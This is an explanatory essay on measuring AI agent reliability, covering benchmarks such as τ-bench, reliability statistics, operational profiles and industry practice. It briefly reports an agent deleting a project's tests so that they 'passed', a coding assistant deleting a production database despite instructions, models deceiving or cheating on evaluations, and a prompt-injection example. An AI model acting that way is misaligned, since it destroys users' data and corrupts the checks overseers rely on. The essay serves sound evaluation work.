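# Why testing AI agents is regarded as unsolved, and how to judge claims that it has been solved

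## What an agent test measures and what a reliability claim must state

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions over several steps, such as searching a database, editing a file, running a program or issuing a refund. It chooses each step based on what the previous one returned. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research. Developers routinely test agents by giving them tasks and deciding by some rule whether they succeeded. People disagree about how much the results show about an agent's behaviour in use, where it will meet situations outside the test and may fail today at a task it completed yesterday. Many researchers and developers consider measuring such reliability an unsolved problem, while some companies advertise products that guarantee reliability.

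### One refund, from request to score

The *scaffold* is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt, the tools and any memory, and runs the loop in which the model proposes an action and receives the result. A test always covers the model and the scaffold together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states this explicitly.

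A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer service in which a second language model plays the customer. One of its tasks shows all the parts of an agent test. The setting is an online shop with 500 invented customers and 1,000 invented orders. The agent has a written store policy and fifteen tools, seven of which change the shop's database. The database and tools make up the *environment*. The model playing the customer, Mei Davis, has instructions hidden from the agent. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both figures. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

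A successful attempt goes roughly like this. Davis writes her request. The policy requires the agent to identify her first, so it asks for her name and postcode and uses a lookup tool to get her customer number. A second tool retrieves the order, which can be returned because its status is "delivered". The bottle cost $54.04. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot do both. The agent looks up cheaper beds and chairs, calculates that the exchange would save $41.64, and tells her both amounts. She chooses the return. The agent lists the details, she confirms, and the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card. The tool changes the order's status to "return requested", and Davis ends the conversation.

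That one attempt is a *run*, and the full record of its messages, tool calls and results is the *trajectory*. The *grader* decides whether the run succeeded, and it can be a program, a person, or another model (an *LLM judge*). In this case a program makes two checks. It compares the final database with the only correct final state, which was fixed in advance, and it searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". Each check yields 0 or 1, and the run's score is their product. The agent's result on the shop part of the benchmark is its average score over all 115 tasks.

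The grader checks the database because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. But as Yao and colleagues point out, an agent could still score 1 if it broke the store's policy by issuing the return without waiting for Davis to confirm. A score of 0 can also be misleading. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, reports that despite several revisions, τ-bench still contains tasks that no agent could solve or that lack a single right answer.

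GAIA and SWE-bench Verified are two other benchmarks that come up often in this field. GAIA tests a general assistant on questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. SWE-bench Verified tests a coding agent on real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

### How this differs from an ordinary software test

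Suppose a programmer writes a function that computes the refund for a returned item. She tests it by giving it an order and checking that it returns 54.04. The function always gives the same output for the same input, only one output is right, running it doesn't change the shop's records, and she chose the input format. None of this is true of the refund agent. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the change as a shift from asking whether an output is correct to asking whether a system behaved correctly over time and under uncertainty.

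An agent's results vary by chance, partly because the model generates text by sampling from probabilities. Developers can switch off much of this randomness, but not all of it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) switched it off where they could and ran every task five times, but the same agent still sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same task. They attribute the remaining variation to factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load. In τ-bench, the simulated customer adds more variation because it words its request differently each time.

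An agent can also do the job properly in many ways. It may look up the chair before the bed, or ask for an email address instead of a postcode. Anthropic advises against checking for a set sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Sometimes the designers do not foresee the result either. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy when given a flight-booking problem in a successor to τ-bench. It failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better than the expected one.

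An agent's actions also change the situation in which it takes its next action. In another τ-bench task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from one order, but the shop accepts only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged one item first and could then no longer exchange the other. Testers therefore have to restore the environment before every run, because anything left over from an earlier run can help or hinder the agent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history of earlier attempts.

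Finally, the input is ordinary language, and nobody can list everything a customer might write. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" ask for the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed considerably in how well they handled such rewording. Oddly, they also found that most models handled technical faults, such as a tool returning an error, better than paraphrases.

### Reliability, capability and average accuracy

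Engineers define *reliability* as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period, or number of tasks, under stated conditions. The definition needs an *input distribution*: the situations that the system meets in use, each weighted by how often it occurs. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the version for a conventional program, whose reliability is the total weight of the inputs on which it behaves correctly. They treat any randomness in the program as one more input. For an agent this amounts to weighting each situation x by the probability p(x) that a run succeeds there:

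R = Σ D(x) · p(x)

where D(x) is the share of situation x in actual use.

A hypothetical agent succeeds on 99% of plain returns and 60% of requests that ask for several things at once. It scores 79.5% on a benchmark that weights the two types equally, and succeeds on about 97% of requests in a shop where 95% are plain returns and the rest are of the second type. Both figures are correct, but only the second is the agent's reliability on a single request in that shop.

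The number of tasks matters as much. If an agent fails with probability θ on each task, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it completes T tasks without a failure is (1 − θ)^T. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) applies this formula to safety-critical software. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a reactor protection system that has to act 60 times in thirty years has a 94% chance of never failing. A refund agent with the same rate has a 37% chance of handling 1,000 requests without a failure, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of handling 10,000 without one.

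*Capability*, by contrast, is whether the agent can do the task at all. One success in many attempts is enough to show it, and a common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. (Its counterpart pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, is closer to what a customer wants.) *Average accuracy*, the share of benchmark runs that succeed, falls between these two measures and doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Of two agents with 60% accuracy, one may always succeed on the same six tasks in ten, while the other succeeds six times in ten on every task. The formula for R gives both the same value. The operator of the first can learn which tasks it fails and give those to staff, after which the agent rarely fails. The operator of the second can't do this, because the agent may fail on any task. The two agents differ in *consistency*, the degree to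 which an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability guarantees reliability only in an agent that never makes a mistake. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. These results call for some caution because the study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and its reliability score is not the probability defined above. The score averages consistency, robustness to small changes and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. The study still shows that a gain in accuracy does not prove an equal gain in reliability.

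### The parts of a testable claim

The classical definition assumes an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of demands, and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are currently ill-defined for agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may meet web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and its surroundings keep changing. This is true of agents in general, but it is much less of an obstacle to a claim about one agent in one job, because the person making the claim can state what counts as a failure, which requests are in scope, and under what conditions the claim holds.

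"Our agent is reliable" does nothing of the kind. A version open to testing would read something like this:

> Version 4.2 of the refund agent pays the wrong person, or pays money that store policy forbids, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 refund requests. It makes lesser errors, such as quoting a wrong amount, in fewer than 1 in 50. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, given the agent's present model, scaffold, tools and store policy, and the mix of requests that customers sent in October. The bounds apply for three months from 1 December, or until anyone changes the model, scaffold, tools or policy.

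A reliability claim must first specify the agent, including its scaffold. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that people commonly evaluate agents as models but deploy them as systems, and that many apparent model failures come from other parts of the system. In an example from the Anthropic guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed faults in the grading and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. The model stayed the same, though nobody measured the effects of the two changes separately.

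The claim must also state the input distribution, here last October's requests, and define failure in a way that accounts for severity. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, but one fails by putting a document in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting it. A single failure rate would not distinguish them. The refund claim therefore gives two rates, a strict one for misdirected money and a looser one for mistakes that an apology will fix.

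A failure rate is of little use without a degree of confidence. Ray and Thakkar note that if a test suggests a system fails 3 times in 1,000, we still don't know how sure to be that its true rate exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000, because the estimate might rest on very few runs. They therefore ask for a narrow interval with a high probability of containing the true rate. Both properties are needed, because a narrow interval could be a mere guess, and an interval from 0 to 1 contains the true rate but is uninformative. In the refund claim, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, tests of this kind would give results as good as those observed at most one time in twenty.

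Sellers and buyers most easily forget the period a reliability claim covers, which is the only part of the claim that a finished test cannot establish. Applying November's test results to December assumes that December's customers will resemble October's. A careful claimant states that assumption and what would end the guarantee.

### What Dijkstra's remark rules out

Dijkstra's argument about program testing seems to imply that no number of tests can support such a claim. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he wrote that tests of a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It accepted 2^54 different pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test would therefore cover a negligible fraction of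 the cases. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he extended the argument to random sampling, which he called "hopelessly inadequate" because it would miss whole classes of critical cases.

This argument holds for correctness, and it applies more strongly to agents than to a multiplier, whose possible inputs can at least be counted. No finite set of conversations shows that a refund agent will never misdirect a payment. But the refund claim allows for some failures. Ray and Thakkar distinguish verification, which checks whether any input causes a failure, from reliability estimation, which measures how likely such inputs are in actual use. The reliability calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Suppose an agent fails on 1 request in 100. The probability that it gets through 500 independent requests, drawn at random from real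 use and correctly graded, without a failure is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Five hundred runs without a failure are thus strong evidence against a failure rate that high, even if customers could write infinitely many different messages.

Statistical claims of this kind don't require every case to be right, but they depend on knowing the mix of cases that will occur in operation. Dijkstra refused to rely on such knowledge. He held that a programmer should not need to know which numbers the multiplier would receive, so he required every product to be right. Bertolino and Strigini regard this dependence as the main weakness of the statistical approach, because the estimate deserves trust only if the test inputs resemble those in operation, and that is hard to judge. Dijkstra's worry about missed classes of cases also still applies to rare failures. An agent that makes a ruinous error once in 100,000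 requests would pass the test of 500 runs 99.5% of the time.

A single failure shows that an agent can fail, but not how often it does. Rabanser and colleagues describe an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Nobody can infer from this how often the assistant does such things. When the damage is that serious, an operator may not care about the rate, and may sensibly take away the permission to delete. For milder failures, the right response depends on the rate. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini give testing two roles. The obvious one is finding bugs, which is what Dijkstra's remark is about, and the less obvious one is evaluating reliability.

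His remedy was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model as a whole, but engineers can do it for parts of the scaffold. For example, a tool that rejects any refund above a fixed limit is an ordinary program, so an engineer can prove things about it.

### Three meanings of "solved"

Much of the disagreement over whether anyone has solved agent testing comes from the word "solved." It can mean that a useful method of testing exists, and in that sense the problem has been solved for some time. Anthropic tells teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from failures they have seen, and to keep the tasks an agent has mastered as a check that later versions do not get worse. Such a suite reveals faults, and it lets teams catch many regressions before customers notice them.

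Or it can mean that somebody has tested a given agent well enough for a given use. Like the refund claim, this has to be judged case by case. It may be true of version 4.2 in the shop but false if the agent's model changes or the agent is moved to an airline.

In its most ambitious sense, "solved" means that a general method can certify any agent for any use, and the dispute is mostly about this sense. Such a method would need a general way to obtain the input distribution and a general grader that recognises every failure that matters, and both are missing. The statistics are already available, since the arithmetic of the 500 runs applies to anything that one can sample and grade. Ray and Thakkar's tool gives guaranteed intervals, but it takes the distribution and the grader as given and works on deterministic programs with a finite range of whole-number inputs. An agent has no definite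 failure rate without a stated use, so a certificate for "any use" would have to show that the agent never fails, and Dijkstra's objection applies in full to that claim. The law has not filled the gap either. El Filali and Bedar note that the European Union's AI Act requires model evaluation by standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

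Sellers often slide from the first meaning, a useful method, to the third, universal certification. Running thousands of simulated conversations is useful, but it does not support a promise that the product covers every case. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that, because there is no general certificate, a shop can know nothing about how often its refund agent pays the wrong person.

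## How teams test agents now and what they say is missing

Most of the agent teams that researchers have interviewed rely mainly on people to check the agent's work and have no fixed set of tasks on which to count failures. They would struggle to support a claim as specific as the one about the refund agent. Some of the obstacles they describe are practical, such as a lack of data, but others affect even organisations whose only work is measuring AI systems.

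### How companies check the agents they deploy

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents with real users between April and November 2025. They interviewed the engineers behind 20 of them, 14 in full production and six in pilot use. They also surveyed people who build agents and kept the 86 of 306 valid responses that concerned agents in production or pilot use. Some of these agents had hundreds of users and others more than a million a day.

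Every survey question was optional, and only 31 people said how they evaluated their agents. Respondents could name several methods. Of the 31, 23 (74%) relied on people to check the outputs, 16 (52%) used LLM judges and 13 (42%) used fixed rules. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share relying on people could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Human checking is clearly common, but the survey can't show whether LLM judges are more popular than rules.

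During development, specialists help write test cases and grade the agent's answers. Once the agent is in use, a person may also have to approve what it proposes. At one company, an agent recommends fixes for technical incidents and engineers carry them out. This kind of approval prevents many bad actions, but a team can use it to measure reliability only if someone records how often the engineers reject a recommendation or accept one they later regret.

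Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and an expert reviews the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, the team couldn't tell how often the judge confidently approves a wrong answer.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of an agent to different groups of users and compares the results. A/B tests have an advantage over most benchmarks because their requests come from actual use. They show which version does better, but they don't show how often either one fails unless someone also grades the outcomes. Any failures also affect real users. Of the five teams with a benchmark, four built it from existing material, such as logs and support tickets, and one built it from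 scratch with answers from experts.

Most of the agents also work in short stretches. Of the 60 people who answered this question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. A person can read through ten steps, and many teams would rather restrict what an agent can do than find out what it would do unsupervised.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main difficulty in developing agents. In their survey, 38% of respondents ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But core technical performance also includes robustness and the ability to serve many users, so the figure doesn't measure concern about reliability alone. The interviews support the conclusion more directly. In seven of the 20 cases, the team's tests covered too little, so the team relied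 on expert review while building its own test set.

The sample is skewed. The researchers started with large technology companies in their own professional network and expanded from there, and company policies determined who could talk to them. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The sample includes no companies that had given up on their agents. Teams with such close ties to AI research probably test more carefully than the average company, so benchmarks may be scarcer elsewhere. The study is a year old, and the leading models it mentions, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, have had several successors. Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence of how people work, and warn against reading them as "fixed prevalence estimates".

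### Why few teams have a benchmark

Data is the first thing teams lack. Regulated fields have little public material for making test tasks, so a company has to pay experts to write them. Two of the interviewed teams spent months collecting and labelling examples.

A benchmark built for one client may also be of little use for another. One interviewed company sells agents that talk to callers, and each deployment uses the client's own tools and dialogue adapted to the location, so good testing would require someone to pay for a new test set for each client. The company instead runs A/B tests and adjusts each agent in response to the client's feedback.

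Slow feedback is harder to fix by spending money. Another team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve a patient's treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. If it makes a mistake, the request may still look sound, and the team may learn of the error only when an approval is delayed or somebody loses money. Teams that build coding agents, by contrast, can compile the program and run its tests within minutes. Pan and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why so many companies rely on people to check agents' work, and why they mostly use agents to save time, since time saved is easy to measure.

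Even good tests may need revising when the model changes. Prompts, scaffolds and evaluations become fitted to a particular model's behavior, and a newer model can break an agent that used to work. One team kept an old model running alongside its replacement for this reason. A company that relies on a supplier's model has to test again whenever the supplier retires it, even if the company didn't want to change anything.

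### What 157 open-source projects test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) studied what developers have published rather than what they say in interviews. They examined 157 agent projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each project had at least 100 stars, which are roughly users' bookmarks, and gave a language model a way to act, such as running commands, editing files or controlling a browser. Coding and other software-engineering agents made up almost half the sample.

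Most projects (137, or 87.3%) had conventional functional tests, and 78 (49.7%) had evaluations, benchmarks or something resembling red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Only eight (5.1%) had explicit tests for *prompt injection* or other adversarial attacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a customer could send the refund agent a message containing text that poses as an order from the shop's manager.

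Barriers against dangerous actions were far more common than tests designed to break them. In 148 of the projects, a command chosen by the model could alter the computer it ran on. Of these, 137 had approval or authorisation controls, and 103 had some form of isolation. Such controls may still leave gaps, because agents often have several ways to do the same thing. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a command shell, the file system, a browser and add-on tools. A check on one route may not cover the others, so a developer would have to test each one.

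Dai and colleagues counted visible artifacts without measuring whether they work. A label records that a project contains a test or a safeguard, so one trivial test can get the same label as a thorough suite. The count may also be too low, since developers can run tests they don't publish, and the figure of 5.1% depends on a strict definition of an adversarial test. The study is good evidence that published adversarial tests are rare, but it provides little evidence about how often any of the 157 agents fails.

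### The objection that this is ordinary software testing

Some professional testers find none of this surprising. In *Turns Out Testing is Hard*, Keith Klain (2026) accuses the study of the 157 projects of "novelty laundering", by which he means presenting an old idea under a fashionable name as a discovery. Klain has led software-quality programmes in financial services for more than 25 years, according to the podcast TestGuild. The study recommends checking the whole path from the model's output to its effects, through tools, permissions and stored data, and gives the parts of that path new names. Klain replies that testers already call this "system testing", which means testing the assembled product from end to end instead of its parts alone.

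Klain is right about much of this. Ordinary tests can check whether a refund tool verifies the customer's identity, whether a failed call leaves the database half changed, and whether an approval rule applies on every route, because these are questions about ordinary programs. Most of the gaps in the 157 projects are of this kind. Klain suspects that developers don't know they need such tests, don't know how to write them, or are in too much of a hurry. He quotes someone at a conference on agent development who disliked "all this governance slowing me down". The interviews by Pan and colleagues partly support this account, since the teams said they were prioritizing quality and correctness over security.

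Testers have also dealt with chance variation before. Bertolino and Strigini estimated the failure probabilities of safety-critical software in 1998, and the same arithmetic applies to agents.

The objection falls short on grading. System testing depends on someone being able to say what the right result is. That is easy for a hotel booking and mostly possible for a τ-bench refund, but a judgement of medical necessity takes a specialist, and two specialists may disagree. Testers have faced this problem before in software that makes forecasts or recommendations, but agents bring it into many ordinary jobs at once, and their open-ended input makes it harder.

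An agent may also interfere with its own test. Arize's *The agent reliability gap* describes a case from the software company WorkOS in which an agent was asked to make sure that all the tests passed, and it deleted them. Arize sells tools for testing and monitoring agents, so its general conclusions call for caution, but WorkOS's founder, Michael Grinich, tells this story under his own name. The story shows that this can happen, but not how often. Conventional programs don't search for easier ways to pass a test, so testers rarely have to protect the test from the program.

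Klain's explanation also doesn't fit organisations that only do evaluation. They know how to test and have no product to rush to market, yet they too report that measurement is becoming harder.

### Why measurement gets harder as agents improve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses an agent's capability as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and the agent itself usually needs much less time. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

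On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

One cause is that comparing agents with people is expensive. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its guide to its methods, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If three people complete a 30-hour task, that takes 90 hours of skilled work, and more if others try and fail. Thirty such tasks would take 2,700 hours, more than most people work in a year. A suite that METR (2026) released in January contained 228 tasks. Only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer, though that was more than double the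 previous number.

With so few long tasks, estimates for strong models become imprecise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra noted that the staff had often guessed how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it, and wrote that it had become "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels". By May, METR was warning that its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The tasks in the November update raised that limit, but horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, so doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps the suite useful for only about four more months.

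The human times are themselves uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every treatment of these times that it tested. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of ten hours could really be anything from about four to 23. That uncertainty is tolerable for someone tracking how fast AI is improving, but it is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular ten-hour job.

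Running the tests is also slow. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, though its roughly 1,000 runs, six per task, could in theory finish in a day. It takes longer because equipment fails, tasks turn out to need repair, and reviewers have to examine runs in which the agent may have cheated.

All of these horizons are for success rates of 50% or, at best, 80%, far below what most customers would accept. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success, which it says would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If a design mistake makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent fails 1% of the time. That hardly affects a measurement at 50% success, but at 99% it accounts for every failure the agent is allowed.

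Everything so far concerns tasks that a program can check. METR's update also included tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Measuring progress on such tasks takes experts' time, and their verdicts become a source of error. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, welcomed the new tasks and said that much more work was needed.

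If models could write good evaluations, the shortage of tests might soon end. The failed evaluation designs in METR's result make this less likely in the near term for research like METR's, but they don't rule out a model drafting useful test cases for a job as narrow as refunds.

People disagree about how well strong results on checkable tasks predict performance in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks, including METR's. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are a commentator's own calculations, and they rely on extrapolated horizons rather than ones METR measured. It is still plausible that horizons are shorter in real work, since METR describes its tasks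 as "cleaner" than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

### Who else says that testing falls short

Developers of the leading models describe similar difficulties. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) states that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that good evaluations are "hard to build". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier that testing "becomes more difficult" as models improve, partly because more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests, though he thought a lot of progress was possible within one or two years. These remarks are more credible because they are awkward for a company that sells the models. But Amodei was also arguing for slower development, which gave him a reason to stress the difficulty. Both statements are about whether a model is safe. A shop that wants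 to know how often its agent misdirects a refund has a smaller problem, and it can define failure for itself.

Klain (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, objects to Amodei's remark because talk of models deceiving tests treats them like people and sidesteps the responsibility of those who deploy them. The point about responsibility holds even if one accepts describing models that way. A company that can't establish how a system behaves can still decide not to release it, or to release it for fewer uses.

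Companies that sell help with testing also say that customers need it. In an interview titled *Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap* (Bronsdon, 2026), Alex Ratner, head of the AI data company Snorkel AI, describes an "evaluation gap" that keeps agents out of real business work. Arize reaches a similar conclusion from 14 anonymous interviews. Both companies profit if readers believe them, and 14 interviews are weak evidence for any claim about the industry. Their diagnosis deserves attention mainly because it matches that of Pan and colleagues, who were not selling a testing product.

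Hamel Husain, a consultant who has specialised in AI evaluation for three years, is less sympathetic to the complaint that agents are hard to evaluate. In *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, he argues that when developers find a product's output hard to verify, its users often do too, and in the worst case must redo the work to check it. He advises companies to design for easy verification before they build any tests. An agent that prepares insurance requests could, for instance, quote the passage of the medical record behind each statement, so that a clinician can confirm it in seconds. The clinician could then catch an invented diagnosis the same day, but the team would still have to wait to learn whether the insurer accepts the argument.

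## Matching the test to real use

The claim about version 4.2 of the refund agent depends on the mix of requests that customers sent in October, so the team testing it has to find out what that mix was and build a test that resembles it. A team can run thousands of test conversations, grade every one correctly and still get the wrong failure rate if customers' real conversations are different.

### The operational profile

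Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. The standard treatment is *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993), by John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories. An *operational profile* is a list of the things people ask a system to do, with the probability of each. It is a practical version of the input distribution D(x) that groups individual inputs into types an engineer can count. In Musa's procedure, the engineer identifies, in order, the organisations that will buy the system, the people who will use it, the modes it runs in, the functions those people need and the operations that carry out those functions, estimating probabilities at each stage.

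Most of this is quick for the refund agent. The shop is the only buyer, and its customers are the users. The modes might be ordinary trading and the weeks after Christmas, when returns surge. Someone then draws 1,000 conversations at random from October's log, reads them and sorts them into types such as plain returns, exchanges, disputed charges and several requests at once. The number of conversations of each type gives the profile. For a type that makes up 30% of requests, the sample will be within about three percentage points of the true share, but it has a 13.5% chance of completely missing a type that makes up 0.2%.

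El Filali and Bedar count the tools and the starting state of the environment as part of an agent's input, so the profile includes these as well as the words customers type. Two customers may both write "I want my money back", one about a parcel that arrived and the other about a parcel lost in the post. The agent has to handle these requests differently, so they belong to different types.

A profile also helps teams separate *coverage* from *weighting*, two aims that are easily confused. Coverage means that the test includes every type of situation at least once, and weighting means that each type counts towards the result in proportion to how often it occurs. A suite with ten cases for each of 50 types covers the shop well and will find many faults. But its unweighted average can't be used as a failure rate, because it counts a rare dispute with a bank as much as a plain return.

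Benchmarks made for comparing models often deliberately depart from any profile of real use. El Filali and Bedar relay advice from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, to leave room for progress. This is sensible for ranking models, but a shop would learn almost nothing from such a hard test about how its agent would handle real customers. Press also advises asking whether a system that solved the benchmark would make a person more productive. This is useful both for ranking models and for predicting how they will perform in real use, because it rules out artificial puzzles and favours tasks like the real bug reports in SWE-bench.

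Even real tasks may come from a setting unlike the one where the agent will be used. Jarmak writes for large organisations whose code spans many interdependent projects. In Jarmak's view, it is an assumption that results from a public benchmark built on single projects apply to such a codebase, and that assumption needs its own test.

### Where the cases come from

The natural starting point is a random sample of logged conversations, because it contains requests in roughly the proportions customers make them and preserves their own spelling, impatience and half-finished sentences. Complaints and conversations that staff had to take over are the easiest to collect, but they overrepresent failures. A new product has no logs, and existing logs record what people asked of the previous system. If the shop's old chatbot could not handle exchanges, customers learned to phone instead, and the logs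 understate how many of them want an exchange.

To use a logged case as a test, the team has to remove names and card numbers, decide what the right outcome would have been, and rebuild the order database as it stood that day. Agents add a further difficulty because the customer's second message was a reply to the old agent. Once the new agent asks a different question, the rest of the record no longer fits.

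Simulated users solve this last problem. The model that plays Mei Davis in τ-bench can respond to anything the agent writes, and a team can run the conversation as often as it likes. But her goals come from the model's instructions, and the model may make her more patient and articulate than a real customer who has lost $54. A team with a log of real conversations can check for this by comparing them with simulated ones on measures such as length, number of requests and the share of customers who give up.

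Experts can write test cases that aren't in any log, such as a fraud that the refund manager has seen at another shop, and they can supply the right answers. But their time is expensive, and they write down the cases they remember, which are rarely the typical ones. They also cannot say from memory how often each type of case occurs.

Testers learn the most per run from deliberately hard cases. An agent will probably handle twenty plain returns correctly, while twenty requests in which two store rules conflict may expose several faults. Hard cases are also the only practical way to measure performance on rare types. Jarmak's example is about checking an automated grader, but the sampling problem is the same for an agent. Out of every 1,000 items, 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 will contain about two defective items, so a single missed defect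 changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the sample has 40 of each kind, one miss changes it by 2.5 points. However, the plain average of such a sample doesn't describe the whole stream, so testers have to reweight it.

### What wrong weights do to a result

Suppose that an agent succeeds on 98% of routine requests and 60% of hard ones. Its developers test it on a set that is 90% routine:

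0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 60% = 94.2%

In the shop, only 70% of requests are routine:

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 60% = 86.6%

Based on the test, the shop would expect 58 failures in every 1,000 requests, but it gets 134, more than twice as many. This happens even though the grader made no mistakes and the agent behaved exactly as it did in the test.

More test runs make the developers more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval stretches from about 90% to 99%, which might leave a cautious reader with some doubt. With 10,000 runs, it narrows to between 93.7% and 94.7%. The true figure lies outside both intervals because they account for chance variation in sampling, but not for sampling from the wrong mix.

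If the developers recorded the type of each request, they can correct the score without new runs. They keep the two success rates, replace the weights with those from October's log, and get 86.6%. Only 100 of the test's 1,000 runs were hard cases, so the reweighted figure has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, even if the developers know the 70/30 split exactly. A test of the same size that copied the shop's mix, with 700 routine and 300 hard cases, would have a margin of 1.8 points.

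Developers can get a smaller margin of error from the same number of runs than copying the mix would give. The margin is smallest when they give each type of case runs in proportion to its share of use multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its success rate. Here that means 400 routine and 600 hard cases, for a margin of 1.5 points. A test set that is harder than real use can therefore give a better estimate of the success rate in real use, provided that its makers know each type's share of real use and weight the results accordingly.

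### Why more simulated customers do not help

A supplier of testing software might offer to run an agent against 10,000 simulated personas, each with its own age, mood and way of writing. If S(x) is the share of situation x in the simulation and D(x) its share in real use, then the simulation's error, even with unlimited runs, is

Σ (S(x) − D(x)) · p(x)

The number of personas does not appear in this expression, so doubling it gives twice as many draws from S but does not change S. If ten thousand personas are all written to ask for one thing at a time, none of them represents a customer who asks for three things at once. Even this assumes the favourable case, in which the agent treats simulated and real customers alike, so that p(x) is the same for both.

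If the test omits a type of request entirely, reweighting the results can't correct for it, because nobody has measured the agent's success rate on that type. Suppose 5% of customers send a photograph of a damaged item, but the test contains no photographs. If the agent succeeds on 98% of everything else, its true success rate could be anywhere from 93.1%, if it always fails on photographs, to 98.1%, if it never does. A team that works only from simulations doesn't even know what share of customers send photographs.

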